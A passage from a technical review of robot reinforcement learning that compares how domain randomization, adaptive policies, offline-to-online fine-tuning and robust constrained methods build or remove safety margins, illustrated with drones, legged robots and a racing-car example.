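Ferede and colleagues expected their racing drone to benefit from such information but found no clear gain. They gave the policy its last one, two or three actions, either from consecutive steps or 0.1 seconds apart, and did the same with past states. They also gave it the true parameters of the simulated drone, either exact or with 10 or 20 per cent noise. As usual, they trained each variant for 100 million steps and tested it in 1,000 simulated flights.

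The short histories may reveal little, because three consecutive steps cover only 0.03 seconds, less than the motors' measured lag of 0.04 seconds. But this is not the whole explanation, because the policy with the exact parameters did no better even though it had nothing to infer.

Access to the drone's parameters could probably have improved the policy. In simulation, the team's general policy earned roughly a fifth less reward on each drone than the policy specialised for that drone and trained without randomization. A policy given the parameters could in principle fly each drone as well as its specialist. If the team tested the extra inputs over the general policy's wide range, which seems likely, there was substantial room to increase the reward.

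That points to the training as the cause. Ferede and colleagues suggest that the policy may have needed longer training, different settings or another representation of the parameters. They had also chosen the size of the drone's network before they added the new inputs. Kumar and colleagues trained their walking policy for 1.2 billion steps, 12 times as many as Ferede and colleagues, and used a separate network to compress the parameters. When they instead fed the history directly to a single policy, it had unnatural gaits and performed poorly in simulation.

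Extra inputs can also hurt performance. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) reports that, on tasks that need no memory, a robot policy with 120 steps of history did significantly worse than versions with 16 steps or none. The paper's design, which learns when to use its memory, avoided most of this loss. It also learned to adjust how fast it flings a cloth to suit the cloth's unknown mass. These policies imitate demonstrations, so the result may not apply to a drone that learns by trial and error.

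### Caution that fades with evidence

A controller with memory holds back while the dynamics are unknown, reduces its margin as evidence grows, and stops holding back once it knows them. Suppose the braking test at $w=2$ shows only which band the limit is in: 8 to 9, 9 to 10, 10 to 11, or 11 to 12. The driver should then take the bend at the lower end of that band, which is 9.5 on average. Ten laps earn 93.5 points on average, compared with 98 after an exact test and 80 with no test.

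How cautious such a controller seems depends on when it is measured. On a nominal car with a limit of 10, the driver with the exact test takes the bend at 8 on the first lap and at 10 from then on. This driver looks as cautious as the fixed one in a one-lap trial, but shows no caution in a trial that starts on the second lap. Results from short trials, such as 12-second drone flights, therefore don't establish how an adaptive policy behaves later in a run.

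By giving up caution, the driver also loses protection against changes in grip. If dust lowers the limit from 10 to 9 on the sixth lap, the fixed driver at 8 stays on the track and the driver who has settled at 10 slides off. For much the same reason, OpenAI's simulated hand dropped the cube more often after the physics changed. Kumar and colleagues' student keeps updating its estimate, which helps if a change shows in the robot's movements before it causes a fall. On a track where the grip can change, the driver has to keep testing the brakes and drive somewhat below the measured limit between tests.

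## Why caution lowers peak performance and how it is removed

A controller with memory can drop its caution during a run, once it has identified the dynamics. Engineers also remove caution between runs, by measuring the machine more precisely or by training the policy further on data from it. Whether removing caution reduces safety depends on why the policy was slow.

### Where the lost performance goes

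Part of the loss comes from using one policy for many dynamics. In the hidden-limit example with $w=2$, the top safe speed lies between 8 and 12, and a driver who cannot see it does best at 8. That loses 2 points on the nominal car and 4 on the car with the most grip. More training cannot recover these points, because 8 is already the best speed for a driver who does not know the limit.

Another part of the performance loss comes from the difficulty of learning, which made training collapse for Bai and colleagues' four-legged robots when the ranges were wide from the start. Longer training, a larger network or gradually widening the ranges can recover this part without reducing the policy's safety margin.

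Testing only under the nominal dynamics also favours less cautious controllers, because it measures the speed lost to caution but not the crashes that caution prevents. Suppose three drivers trained with ranges of 0, 2 and 4 take the bend at 10, 8 and 7. On the nominal car, whose limit is 10, their scores equal their speeds, so an engineer who selects by nominal score keeps the first driver. If the cars in use have limits between 8 and 12, that driver crashes half the time and averages 5, while the other two still average 8 and 7.

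The same selection can happen within a single training run. Engineers often save many versions of a policy as it learns. If they keep the version with the best nominal score, they will tend to pick a less cautious one, even though every version trained on the full range of dynamics.

### Better measurements and narrower ranges

The most direct remedy is to reduce the uncertainty. If the engineer measures the limit to within 0.5 either way, the best speed rises from 8 to 9.5, and the car still never slides. With independent measurement errors, narrowing the range to a quarter takes about 16 times as many measurements. More measurements do not reduce a systematic error, though. If the engineer puts the limit at 10, give or take 0.5, and the real limit is 9, a driver at 9.5 slides off every time.

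Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, saw both outcomes with the TRON 1, a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kilograms. In simulation, they tested it with a 15-kilogram load on its torso and, separately, on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. Both conditions were outside their narrow training range (loads up to 3 kilograms, friction from 0.4 to 1.2) but within their wide range (loads up to 20 kilograms, friction from 0.05 to 1.5).

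They also trained an adaptive policy on the wide range, using the teacher-and-student method of rapid motor adaptation. For a fourth controller, they estimated the load and friction from recorded movements and trained a policy for exactly those values. Their own method, in the last row of the table, fine-tunes the narrow-range policy on data from the target condition. Success is the share of 100 ten-second stretches that the robot completed without failure, averaged over three training runs.

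| Controller | Success, heavy load | Speed error, heavy load (m/s) | Success, slippery floor | Speed error, slippery floor (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 3.3% | 1.29 | 53.7% | 0.52 |
| Wide range | 0% (crouched) | – | 0% (crouched) | – |
| Wide range, adaptive | 70.0% | 0.44 | 94.7% | 0.28 |
| Estimated load and friction | 96.0% | 0.32 | 0% | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuned on target data | 97.3% | 0.24 | 98.7% | 0.27 |

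Estimating the parameters worked well for the load, but on the slippery floor the friction estimate was 0.89, more than three times the true value, and the resulting policy failed on every stretch. The adaptive policy, trained for a wide range of floors, succeeded on most stretches.

Under the wide-range policy, the robot crouched so low that it walked on its knees. Dai and colleagues counted this as failure because the task is upright walking, so the score of zero does not mean that the robot fell. They attribute the crouch to the wide range, since a low centre of mass keeps the robot stable under many conditions. The robot crouched even though the reward penalizes a low body and contact by anything except the feet. The adaptive policy had the same range and did not walk on its knees, so the wide-range policy may also have settled on a poor solution.

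Engineers can also narrow the randomization range when they know the machine well. In real-world tests, Ferede and colleagues' 5-inch drone flew faster when trained with 10 per cent randomization than with 30, and Xie and colleagues' robot trotted faster when trained with none. However, the drone failed in real flight when trained with no randomization, so it needed some even with a good estimate of its parameters.

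### Fine-tuning on data from the real robot

Dai and colleagues' own method replaces the two estimated numbers with a learned model of the robot's movement. They train a walking policy in the simulator with the narrow range, along with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state. They then run 20 versions of the policy on the robot under the new condition and record about 30 minutes of data. They train the network on this data until its predictions match the robot's movement in that condition. Finally, they train the policy further inside the network, without more time on the robot.

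Under the heavy load, adapting the network cut its error in predicting forward speed from 0.49 to 0.11 metres per second. The variety of the recorded data also mattered. In a separate check with a fixed total of 40,000 recorded steps, fine-tuning reached a normalized return of 0.15 with data from a single policy and 0.90 with data from 320 policies. A network trained on only one way of walking can predict stable walking for a policy that actually falls immediately.

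The method is still somewhat pessimistic. Like MOPO, it reduces the reward by an amount that grows with the network's uncertainty. On the slippery floor, the fine-tuned policy succeeded 93.6 per cent of the time with a moderate penalty, 77.6 per cent with none and 60.4 per cent with one ten times as strong. The policy could exploit the network's mistakes when there was no penalty, and the strong penalty kept it from changing much.

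On the real robot, the narrow-range policy failed every trial, both with the load and on oiled plastic. After fine-tuning, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oiled plastic. These samples are small. A robot that fails one time in three would still succeed five times in a row about 13 per cent of the time. Dai and colleagues do not report how often the robot fell during the 30 minutes of data collection, but it probably fell often if the starting policy always failed with the load. They name safer data collection as a goal for further work.

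This experiment shows a way to avoid caution. The fine-tuned policy was never trained on the wide range, so it never learned to crouch. It walked more accurately than the adaptive policy under the load and used about a third less power. However, Dai and colleagues tested only the policy that had adapted to each condition under that condition.

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) took a policy trained in simulation and continued its training on a real robot arm. The simulated joints' stiffness and damping had varied very widely, from 10 to 1,000, so the policy suited no particular arm especially well. The arm had to reach a target using two joints and stay there without turning either joint past a safety limit. On the real arm, the policy trained for 100 episodes on each of four targets in turn.

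They compared four ways of doing this. The policy could maximize the reward alone, or also keep a separate safety cost below a limit. In each case it could change freely, or the training could hold it near its starting point with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\rho)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\rho)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\rho_i-\tilde\rho_i)^2$$

Here $\rho_i$ are the weights of the policy network, $\tilde\rho_i$ are their values after training in simulation, and $F_i$ measures how strongly each weight affected the policy's actions in simulation. Weights with a small $F_i$ can change almost freely, while those with a large $F_i$ stay near $\tilde\rho_i$.

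Maximizing the reward alone raised it slightly, but the arm sped up, overshot the target and hit its joint limits. This may be partly because the arm loses points at every step in proportion to its distance from the target, and hitting a limit ends the episode and stops the losses. Ending early can therefore increase the arm's total reward, whereas the racing car loses future reward when its episode ends early.

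Adapting to the real arm with the safety cost included made the policy more careful near joint limits, where the arm approached targets more slowly or stopped short of them. Without the term that holds the weights in place, the policy did well on its current target but noticeably worse on the other three. Only the version with both the safety cost and that term did better than the original policy over all four targets together.

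Josifovski and colleagues also tested a harder task, in which the arm had to reach a box and grasp it without a collision. On the real arm, the original policy grasped the box 20 per cent of the time, and the adapted policy with both protections did so 60 per cent of the time. The average collision cost fell from 0.1 to zero. The success rates come from five training runs, so they may represent one grasp in five against three in five.

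A lighter approach keeps the physics simulator and learns only a correction to it. Suppose the simulated car has a friction coefficient of 0.8 and the real one runs wide at 2.7 metres per second. An engineer can train a small network to alter the simulated steering command until the simulated car runs wide in the same way, then continue training the policy in the corrected simulator. ASAP, a 2025 method for humanoid robots, corrects the simulator's actions in this way. Like Dai and colleagues' network, the correction is limited by the real data used to train it. If the real car has never gone faster than 2.7 metres per second, the correction for 3 metres per second is a guess.

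### Why leftover pessimism slows learning

A policy trained on a fixed log can also keep learning from new experience, which researchers call *offline-to-online fine-tuning*. This should make pessimism unnecessary, because the controller can now try unfamiliar actions and see what happens. In practice, pessimism can keep the controller from trying those actions, so it doesn't get the data that would correct the pessimism.

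In the earlier example of conservative Q-learning, the logged driver took the bend at the faster speed on 10 per cent of laps. The penalty lowered the estimate for that speed from 11 points to 9, so the policy chose the slower one. If the policy now drives as many new laps as the log contains, all at the slower speed, and the penalty stays the same, the faster speed's share of the data falls from 10 to 5 per cent. Its estimate then falls to 11 − 0.5 × (0.5/0.05 − 1), or 6.5. The new laps therefore make the policy less likely to choose the faster speed, even though it is worth 1 point more.

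*AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) described the problem early on, using the simulated HalfCheetah runner. An offline method that kept the policy close to the logged behaviour started well but then improved very slowly. Such methods often fit a model of the logged behaviour, and Nair and colleagues found that this model became less accurate as new data arrived. When they loosened the constraint, performance dipped at the start of fine-tuning.

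In *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Kay and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect with a method whose only source of caution is a term that keeps each action near the logged one. They trained policies on eight logs from four simulated robots, then fine-tuned each for 200,000 steps both with and without the term. Policies improved slowly when the term was kept. Some collapsed at first when it was removed, but by the end they always matched or beat the policies that kept it.

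They then kept the term but left the old log out of the fine-tuning data. The policy now had to stay near its own recent actions instead of the logged driver's, and it matched or outperformed the unconstrained version on six of the eight logs. Much of the slowness therefore came from tying the policy to old behaviour.

### Why sudden removal can ruin a good policy

The collapse starts in the *critic*, the network that estimates values. In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) trained a HalfCheetah policy with conservative Q-learning, then fine-tuned it with an ordinary method. When the fine-tuning used only new data, the average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000.

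In another test, they replaced the pessimistic critic with one trained on the same log without pessimism, and started from the same policy. When the log came from fairly skilled policies and covered a narrow set of actions, the policy lost what it had learned, and its average return fell to zero at one point. On a log of random behaviour, which covered many actions, the two critics did about equally well. Luo, Kay and colleagues likewise found worse collapses with less varied logs.

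Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, attribute the collapse to the critic overestimating a state that is missing from the log. In the car example, suppose that entering a bend fast leads to a wide line at the exit, where the logged driver never went. Offline training has never corrected the critic's value for that line, which happens to be 13 points, while the familiar entry is worth 10. Once the car tries the fast entry, the estimated value of that entry becomes about 0.1 + 0.99 × 13, or 13 points. The policy then switches to the fast entry and keeps losing reward until the critic learns the wide line's true value.

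Policies that start out better can lose more performance during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained policies on logs of different quality for three simulated robots, then fine-tuned them with an ordinary method. On HalfCheetah, the best initial policies lost the most. On Hopper and Walker2d, all the policies dropped to roughly the level of random behaviour before they recovered. Such drops are acceptable in simulation, but Wang and colleagues point out that a hospital's heating system cannot make patients uncomfortable while it learns to save energy.

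### Releasing pessimism in stages

Lee and colleagues reduce the pessimism gradually. Their method starts with several pessimistic critics and averages them, so that one critic's overestimate counts for less. It then trains on a mixture of new data and the logged data most similar to it. As new data accumulate, the estimates for actions the robot has now tried rise towards their real values. Other teams found that this did not fully prevent the initial drop in performance. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which the method sometimes had the best final performance but often fell sharply at the beginning.

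Wang and colleagues divide each episode between two policies. The offline policy controls the robot at first, and a policy that learns more freely takes over for the last steps, where a mistake has less time to do damage. The second policy's share grows only when the estimated combined return is at least as high as before. On HalfCheetah with an expert's log, the second policy ended up controlling fewer than 100 of 1,000 steps. With a mediocre log, its share grew quickly. Across nine combinations of robot and log, the method ultimately improved performance about as much as the ordinary method did, with a much smaller drop during training.

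*Calibration* addresses a different fault. Suppose pessimistic training gives the familiar speed a value of 6 when its true value is 10. During fine-tuning, the car tries a clumsy line and correctly learns that its value is 8. The policy then abandons the familiar speed for the worse action. Cal-QL, a calibrated version of conservative Q-learning, keeps learned values from falling below the value of a reference policy. If the reference is the logged driver, whose value is 9, the familiar speed can't fall below 9 and so stays above the clumsy line.

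Luo, Xie and colleagues rebuild the critic before fine-tuning. They re-estimate the offline policy's value without pessimism, then lower the estimate of any action that the new critic rates above the policy's own choice. When they left out this second step, performance fell sharply and did not recover. During fine-tuning, they keep the policy near the best version so far, which allows it to move away from the logged data as it improves.

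They compared several methods on a maze task for a simulated four-legged robot, using two logs. The table gives normalized scores before and after 200,000 steps of fine-tuning (higher is better).

| Method | What happens to pessimism | Standard log | Diverse log |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Keeps the offline objective | 80.8 → 80.8 | 56.6 → 35.8 |
| PEX | Keeps the offline policy and adds a new one beside it | 85.0 → 96.2 | 12.6 → 16.0 |
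| Cal-QL | Calibrates the values | 80.8 → 97.0 | 23.8 → 71.2 |
| Rebuilt critic, with TD3 | Removes it from the critic | 92.8 → 95.8 | 38.4 → 52.2 |
| Rebuilt critic, with SAC | Removes it from the critic | 92.8 → 93.6 | 43.8 → 79.8 |
| Rebuilt critic, with PPO | Removes it from the critic | 77.3 → 98.0 | 56.4 → 86.3 |

TD3, SAC and PPO are three standard methods for learning from fresh experience. Keeping the offline objective did not improve the score on one log and lowered it on the other. Over both logs, Cal-QL gained more points than any of the three versions with a rebuilt critic, so the table does not show that a full rebuild is necessary. However, Cal-QL finished above only the TD3 version, and it had more room to improve because its different offline training left it with a lower starting total.

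Li, Zhang and colleagues go further in their 2026 paper. They first train a policy only to imitate the log, without a critic. They then train a new critic on the same data for 0.5 per cent of the total training steps, which is too short for the low returns in the log to spread far through its estimates. On a set of simulated puzzles, one method reached a success rate of about 0.7 with the new critic and less than 0.4 with the inherited one. On most tasks in another benchmark, the two critics did about equally well. The critic can therefore hold back learning, but how much depends on the task.

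The best amount of pessimism also depends on the conditions the policy will face. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained on the same log with different degrees of pessimism. The most pessimistic policy did best when fine-tuned on the original task, but the most optimistic did best when fine-tuned with changed dynamics and a changed reward. This reversal appeared in four settings. A pessimistic policy stays where the log is reliable, which helps only while the log still describes the robot. The policies kept learning, so these results do not show that an optimistic policy is safer when it first encounters the new dynamics.

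The method in that paper, HiP3, therefore keeps a pool of policies with different degrees of pessimism. It ranks them in trials on the target task, and at every step of fine-tuning a selection rule decides which of the best ones controls the robot. Averaged over 12 logs, HiP3 scored 88.6 on the original tasks and 77.3 on the changed tasks, while Cal-QL scored 65.7 and 44.3. A method that learned from scratch, without any log, scored 71.9 and 59.4, so on these tasks offline training could be worse than none if its pessimism was poorly removed. HiP3 still has an early drop in performance.

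### When removing caution is justified

The case for removing a policy's caution rests on four premises:

1. The policy keeps its margin because its training covered a spread of possible dynamics, and the margin is the best response to that spread.
2. New evidence shows that the machine's dynamics in use lie within a smaller part of the spread.
3. That evidence is accurate.
4. The dynamics will stay within the smaller part for as long as the policy runs, or the policy will notice in time when they leave it.

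If all four premises hold, a smaller margin is the best response to the remaining uncertainty, and the old margin only slows the policy down. If the policy was slow because it had learned badly, premise 1 fails, but a faster policy may still be an improvement. The engineer then has to check that the faster policy does not fail more often than the old one anywhere in the original range.

The argument fails if a better score on a nominal test replaces premise 2. In the hidden-limit example, a driver who speeds up from 8 to 10 gains 2 points on the nominal car. If someone has measured this car's limit as 10, the gain is real. If the limit can still be anywhere from 8 to 12, the driver's average falls from 8 points to 5. The two cases have the same policy and test score and differ only in what is known about the car.

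The worse a failure would be, the surer an engineer has to be of the limit. Suppose the limit is exactly 10 with probability $q$ and is otherwise equally likely to be anywhere between 8 and 12. If a crash scores zero, a driver at 10 averages $5+5q$ points, which beats a steady 8 only if $q$ is above 60 per cent. If a crash loses 10 points instead, the average is $10q$, and $q$ has to be above 80 per cent. When the evidence is too weak to justify driving at 10, an intermediate speed may still be better than 8.

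Ferede and colleagues' real flights give good grounds for using the narrower range on that drone. The flights used the drone itself and ran its battery down, so they tested one change that happens in use. But three short flights are little evidence of how the controller would cope with a worn motor or a damaged propeller. The case for leaving out randomization is stronger for Xie and colleagues' trotting robot, because the team had also tested the policy trained without it under an extra load and an added delay.

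Dai and colleagues' policy for the estimated friction shows what happens when premise 3 fails. Their fine-tuned policies meet the intent of the first three premises, since they trained on data from the conditions in which they were to walk. Whether they satisfy premise 4 is an open question. The policy for the heavy load suits a robot that always carries 15 kilograms. For a robot that picks loads up and sets them down, the policy's success with the load comes from a test that covers only some of the conditions of use.

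In Josifovski and colleagues' experiment, the policies that maximized reward alone had data from the real arm, but they gained speed by ignoring the joint limits, which new knowledge about the arm did not justify. The policy that adapted freely under the safety cost fitted one target at the expense of the others, so its gain came partly from a narrower test. Removing caution was best justified in the policy with both the safety cost and a limit on adaptation, because that policy also improved total performance across all four targets. This justification holds only within the original randomization ranges, and Josifovski and colleagues note that the method cannot detect when the real arm has left them.

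Offline-to-online fine-tuning meets the premises by the end of a successful run, because by then the robot has tried the relevant actions under the dynamics of the final test. It has not tried them at the start, so dropping the pessimism at once is unjustified even when dropping it later is right. The same holds for HiP3 on the changed tasks, where the robot learns the new gravity and friction from its own trials. But the scores measure return rather than margin, and only under the dynamics used for fine-tuning, so a policy that gained 20 points this way may have lost protection that no one tested.

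## Whether the caution holds beyond the conditions of training

An engineer may leave a policy's caution in place, hoping it will also protect against conditions that nobody simulated, such as a loose wheel or a wet patch on the track. The policy learned its margin from its training conditions, so the margin helps against a new danger only if that danger calls for a similar response.

### When a margin covers unforeseen conditions

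If training with varied grip leads the racing car to take the 1-metre bend at 2.4 metres per second instead of 2.8, the car needs a friction coefficient of about 0.59 to hold the bend instead of 0.80. The spare grip helps whether the floor is dusty or wet or the tyres are worn, even if the simulator modelled none of these separately.

Lower speed also helps against dangers unrelated to grip. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the car needs about 50 centimetres to stop from 2.8 metres per second and 37 centimetres from 2.4. If an emergency brake engages 40 centimetres from an obstacle, only the slower car stops in time, even though the training simulator contained no obstacles.

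However, protection against unforeseen conditions does not always come from caution. Randomization let Jenelten and colleagues' bicycle robot ride a real trail but did not make it slower in simulation, so caution does not explain the improvement.

### Where the margin is missing

A margin against one kind of change can reduce the margin against another. A policy trained for poor grip may steer the car closer to the inside of a bend to leave room for sliding outwards. If the real steering motor then turns the wheels further than the simulated one did, the car is more likely to leave the track on the inside. Xie and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulated four-legged robots. Randomization let the robots tolerate longer delays but reduced, on average, the strength of the pushes they could withstand.

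Averaging can also hide a high crash rate under some dynamics. Suppose an engineer allows an average of one crash per 100 laps and trains a policy on ten simulated cars. Nine never crash, but one with weak brakes crashes on 10 laps in 100. The average is one, so the policy meets the limit. If the real car has the same weak brakes, it crashes ten times as often as the engineer intended. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives this averaging as one reason domain randomization can break a safety limit on a real machine. The other is that every simulator differs from the real machine in some way.

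Finally, the size of the margin depends on the simulator's penalty for a crash. In the hidden-limit example with $w=4$ and no crash penalty, the best speed was 7, with a crash on 12.5 per cent of draws. If repairing the real car costs the equivalent of 20 points, a speed of 7 averages 3.6 points, while a speed of 6 never crashes and earns 6. The engineer would have to raise the simulated penalty, but a penalty of 2 would be enough to lower the best speed to 6. Lost lap time cannot adequately represent the harm of injuring people.

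### Tests under altered dynamics

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often policies stay within a safety limit after the physics changes. They used five simulated tasks, in which a cart had to swing up a pole and a two-legged and a four-legged robot each had to walk and run. The cart had to stay within a set range, the two-legged robot had to keep its joints from moving too fast, and the four-legged robot had to keep its joints from bending too far. A policy counted as safe if it broke the rule for its task on at most 100 of the 1,000 steps in an episode.

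Every method used this limit as an explicit constraint during training. Whenever the estimated cost exceeded the limit, training lowered the cost; otherwise, it raised the reward. The experiment tests whether training under uncertain dynamics adds protection that still holds when the physics changes. Because of the constraint, it does not test caution that arises from the reward alone.

For the tests, Queeney and Benosman changed the pole's length by up to 25 per cent, the two-legged robot's torso length by up to two thirds, and the density of the four-legged robot's torso by up to half. One version of domain randomization varied the same parameter over the middle half of its test range, and another varied a different parameter, either the pole's mass or the friction of the ground. They also trained policies against an adversary that took over the controls with 5 per cent probability at each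 step and tried to raise the cost.

Their own method needs only one simulator. After each simulated step, it generates five possible next states by randomly increasing or decreasing each component of the robot's movement by up to 20 per cent. One version averages the values of these five states. A risk-averse version gives about 46 per cent of the weight to the worst state and 6 per cent to the best.

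| Training | Tests within the safety limit | Cost relative to ordinary safe training | Reward relative to ordinary safe training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Randomizing the parameter that changed in the tests | 76% | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Randomizing a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Random changes to each movement, averaged | 74% | 0.67 | 1.05 |
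| Random changes to each movement, risk-averse | 80% | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| Adversary | 82% | 0.48 | 1.05 |

Randomizing the wrong parameter gave almost no protection. The share rose from 51 to 55 per cent, a small change given only five training runs per task, and the average cost did not fall. Randomizing the right parameter raised the share to 76 per cent, but many of those tests lay inside the training range, so the figure probably overstates the protection outside it.

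The averaged version of Queeney and Benosman's method comes closest to by-product caution, because it adds no risk aversion. It stayed within the limit in 74 per cent of tests without using any information about which parameter would change. Random changes to every movement may have covered the effects of many physical changes, whereas varying friction covered only the effects of friction. This supports the idea that a margin can protect against unsimulated conditions if the uncertainty in training is broad enough. But even the best method broke the limit in 18 per cent of tests, and the top three methods differ too little to be ranked with confidence.

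The higher rewards in the table are averages over altered physics, so they do not show how much reward each method lost under the nominal dynamics in exchange for safety. When Queeney and Benosman increased the random changes on the two running tasks, the policies stayed within the limit more reliably but earned less reward. The adversarially trained policies also earned less on those tasks.

A wider training range does not guarantee better results, even when it contains the test conditions. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained three standard algorithms on 18 simulated tasks with five degrees of randomization. The two widest ranges contained all the shifted test conditions, while the two narrowest contained none. All three algorithms could benefit from randomization, but the effect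 depended on the task, the algorithm, the range and the test. The study measured return, not safety, so a policy could score well despite occasional dangerous failures.

An engineer also has to choose the range before knowing which conditions will matter. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that this choice still depends on the problem and that overly broad ranges can include situations no policy could handle. It argues for defining the intended operating conditions more precisely, both for training and for assessment before use.

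### Safety limits that allow for wrong dynamics

An explicit limit on unsafe events removes the need to guess the right crash cost. But as Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, warn, a policy that meets the limit in training may easily break it in a real environment with different dynamics. Robust constrained learning therefore requires the policy to meet the limit under every member of a set $U$ of allowed dynamics:

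$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in U}J(\pi,P)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \max_{P\in U}C(\pi,P)\le d$$

The dynamics that most reduce the reward may differ from those that most increase the safety cost. For example, a weak motor makes a car slow but also keeps it from sliding off, while a dusty floor lets it go fast and slide. If training checks the limit on expected total safety cost only under the weak motor, because that is the worst case for reward, the policy can meet the limit and still be unsafe on dust.

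Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, addresses a related flaw in an earlier algorithm, which protected either the reward or the limit against the worst case. Bossens combines the two into one score, $J-\lambda(C-d)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on exceeding the limit. An adversary chooses the dynamics that lower this score the most. It starts from the nominal dynamics and gradually makes them harder, because the worst case may be too difficult at first. In tests with disturbances on inventory management and navigation tasks, the combined score and the gradual adversary together gave the best overall performance.

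The adversary's choice still depends on the penalty weight $\lambda$. Suppose the limit on safety cost is 1, and the car earns 6 points at no safety cost with the weak motor and 10 points at a safety cost of 3 on the dusty floor. At $\lambda=1$ the combined score is 7 with the weak motor and 8 on the dusty floor, so the adversary picks the weak motor and the car doesn't train on the dusty floor. At $\lambda=2$ the scores are 8 and 6, so the adversary picks the dusty floor.

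The guarantee also holds only for dynamics in the set. Bossens builds the set from recorded data, with a margin around each estimated probability that shrinks with more examples. With high probability, the set contains the dynamics that produced the data, but it may not contain those of the same car after a month of tyre wear. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) still describes robust constrained learning as relatively underexplored.

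As and colleagues avoid a search for the worst case and keep ordinary domain randomization. They prove that the safety cost on the real machine cannot exceed

$$\text{average simulated cost}+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\times\text{average mismatch per step}$$

The mismatch is the distance between the next states that the simulator and the real machine would produce, and $L$ measures how sharply future safety costs change with the state. With $\gamma=0.99$, the mismatch is multiplied by $99L$, so a small error at every step can add a large safety cost. Measuring the mismatch requires data from the real machine, so As and colleagues instead run several randomized simulators from the same state and add the disagreement between their predictions to the safety cost. Unlike the penalty in MOPO, this one tightens a safety limit and does not change the reward.

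In reported tests, policies trained this way stayed within their safety limits on two real robots without any practice on them. But disagreement between simulators reveals only the effects of parameters that differ between them. If every simulated car responds instantly to steering, the disagreement cannot reveal that the simulators are all wrong about steering delay. The theorem assumes that the mismatch is bounded and that the penalty is large enough to cover it. A large penalty may also make the policy avoid fast lines that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

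Engineers can also tighten a limit by hand when they move to the real machine. Josifovski and colleagues cut theirs to a tenth of its value in simulation while their robot arm adapted, to reduce unsafe experiments.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar situation

All these methods rely on a set or distribution of dynamics chosen in advance. Another approach lets the controller act normally in familiar situations and switch to safer behavior when it detects an unfamiliar one. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes an early version, in which a robot improves on a working controller by making small random changes to its actions. When a risk function flags an unknown state, the original controller takes over and returns the robot to familiar ones. This works only if the original controller can recover from the unknown state.

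The check can also come before the machine is used. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) measures a policy's uncertainty as the randomization widens step by step. A verification module uses this uncertainty to determine when to stop widening, without running the policy on the target machine. The aim is to avoid using the policy in conditions its training did not cover.

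In Mohammedalamen and colleagues' experiment with digits and clothes, the learner had to discover for itself that asking for help was the safe fallback. On new digits, the most cautious policy classified at least 96 per cent correctly and asked for help at most 2 per cent of the time. When it judged unfamiliar images one at a time, it asked for help on 89 per cent of the clothes and 68 per cent of the letters. The letters it treated as digits were mostly ones that look like digits, such as "o" and "s".

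The result depended on how the method defined the worst case. When the same method had to find a single policy for all the clothing images together, it asked for help on only 29 per cent of them. The networks that are most pessimistic on average over thousands of images may not be the most pessimistic about any particular image. A controller that protects its average performance over many unfamiliar conditions can therefore be much less careful in each of them.

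In a later task, no action was always safe. Answering with digit $a$ earned $a+1$ points if correct and lost $(a+2)/9$ if wrong. On a balanced set of digits, always giving the same answer averages −0.1 points, whatever the digit. But a wrong answer of 0 loses 0.22 points, while a wrong answer of 9 loses 1.22, so the cautious guess for an unreadable image is 0. Mohammedalamen and colleagues report that their method produced cautious behavior in every task they tried, including a simple driving game, though only the rewards were uncertain.

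In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter seek a guarantee that does not require listing the dangers. Their idealized agent assigns probabilities to a large collection of possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until they cover, say, 95 per cent of the total probability, then follows the policy whose worst result across those models is best. If a trusted mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor decide. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with enough pessimism, the agent will probably never cause an event of a chosen class that has not happened before. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

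They also object to robust methods that assume roughly known dynamics everywhere, because somebody would have to observe a failure to know its dynamics, and the method is supposed to prevent failures. But their own agent has to include the true world among its models, and computing the agent's decisions is intractable in general. The theorem also protects only against new events, so it no longer applies to driving off the track if the mentor has already done so once.

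Ebtekar and Cohen simplify the idea in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026). The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes it could also receive $-L$, a large loss that never occurs. Suppose $L$ is 100, the familiar route is worth 0.9 and an untried shortcut would be worth 1 if nothing went wrong. The agent takes the shortcut only if it puts the chance of the large loss below about 0.1 per cent. A long run of good rewards makes the familiar route look safe to the agent, but it still sees a risk of the loss in new situations. If the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until it recovers. The mentor has to know a safe action but need not recognize every danger.

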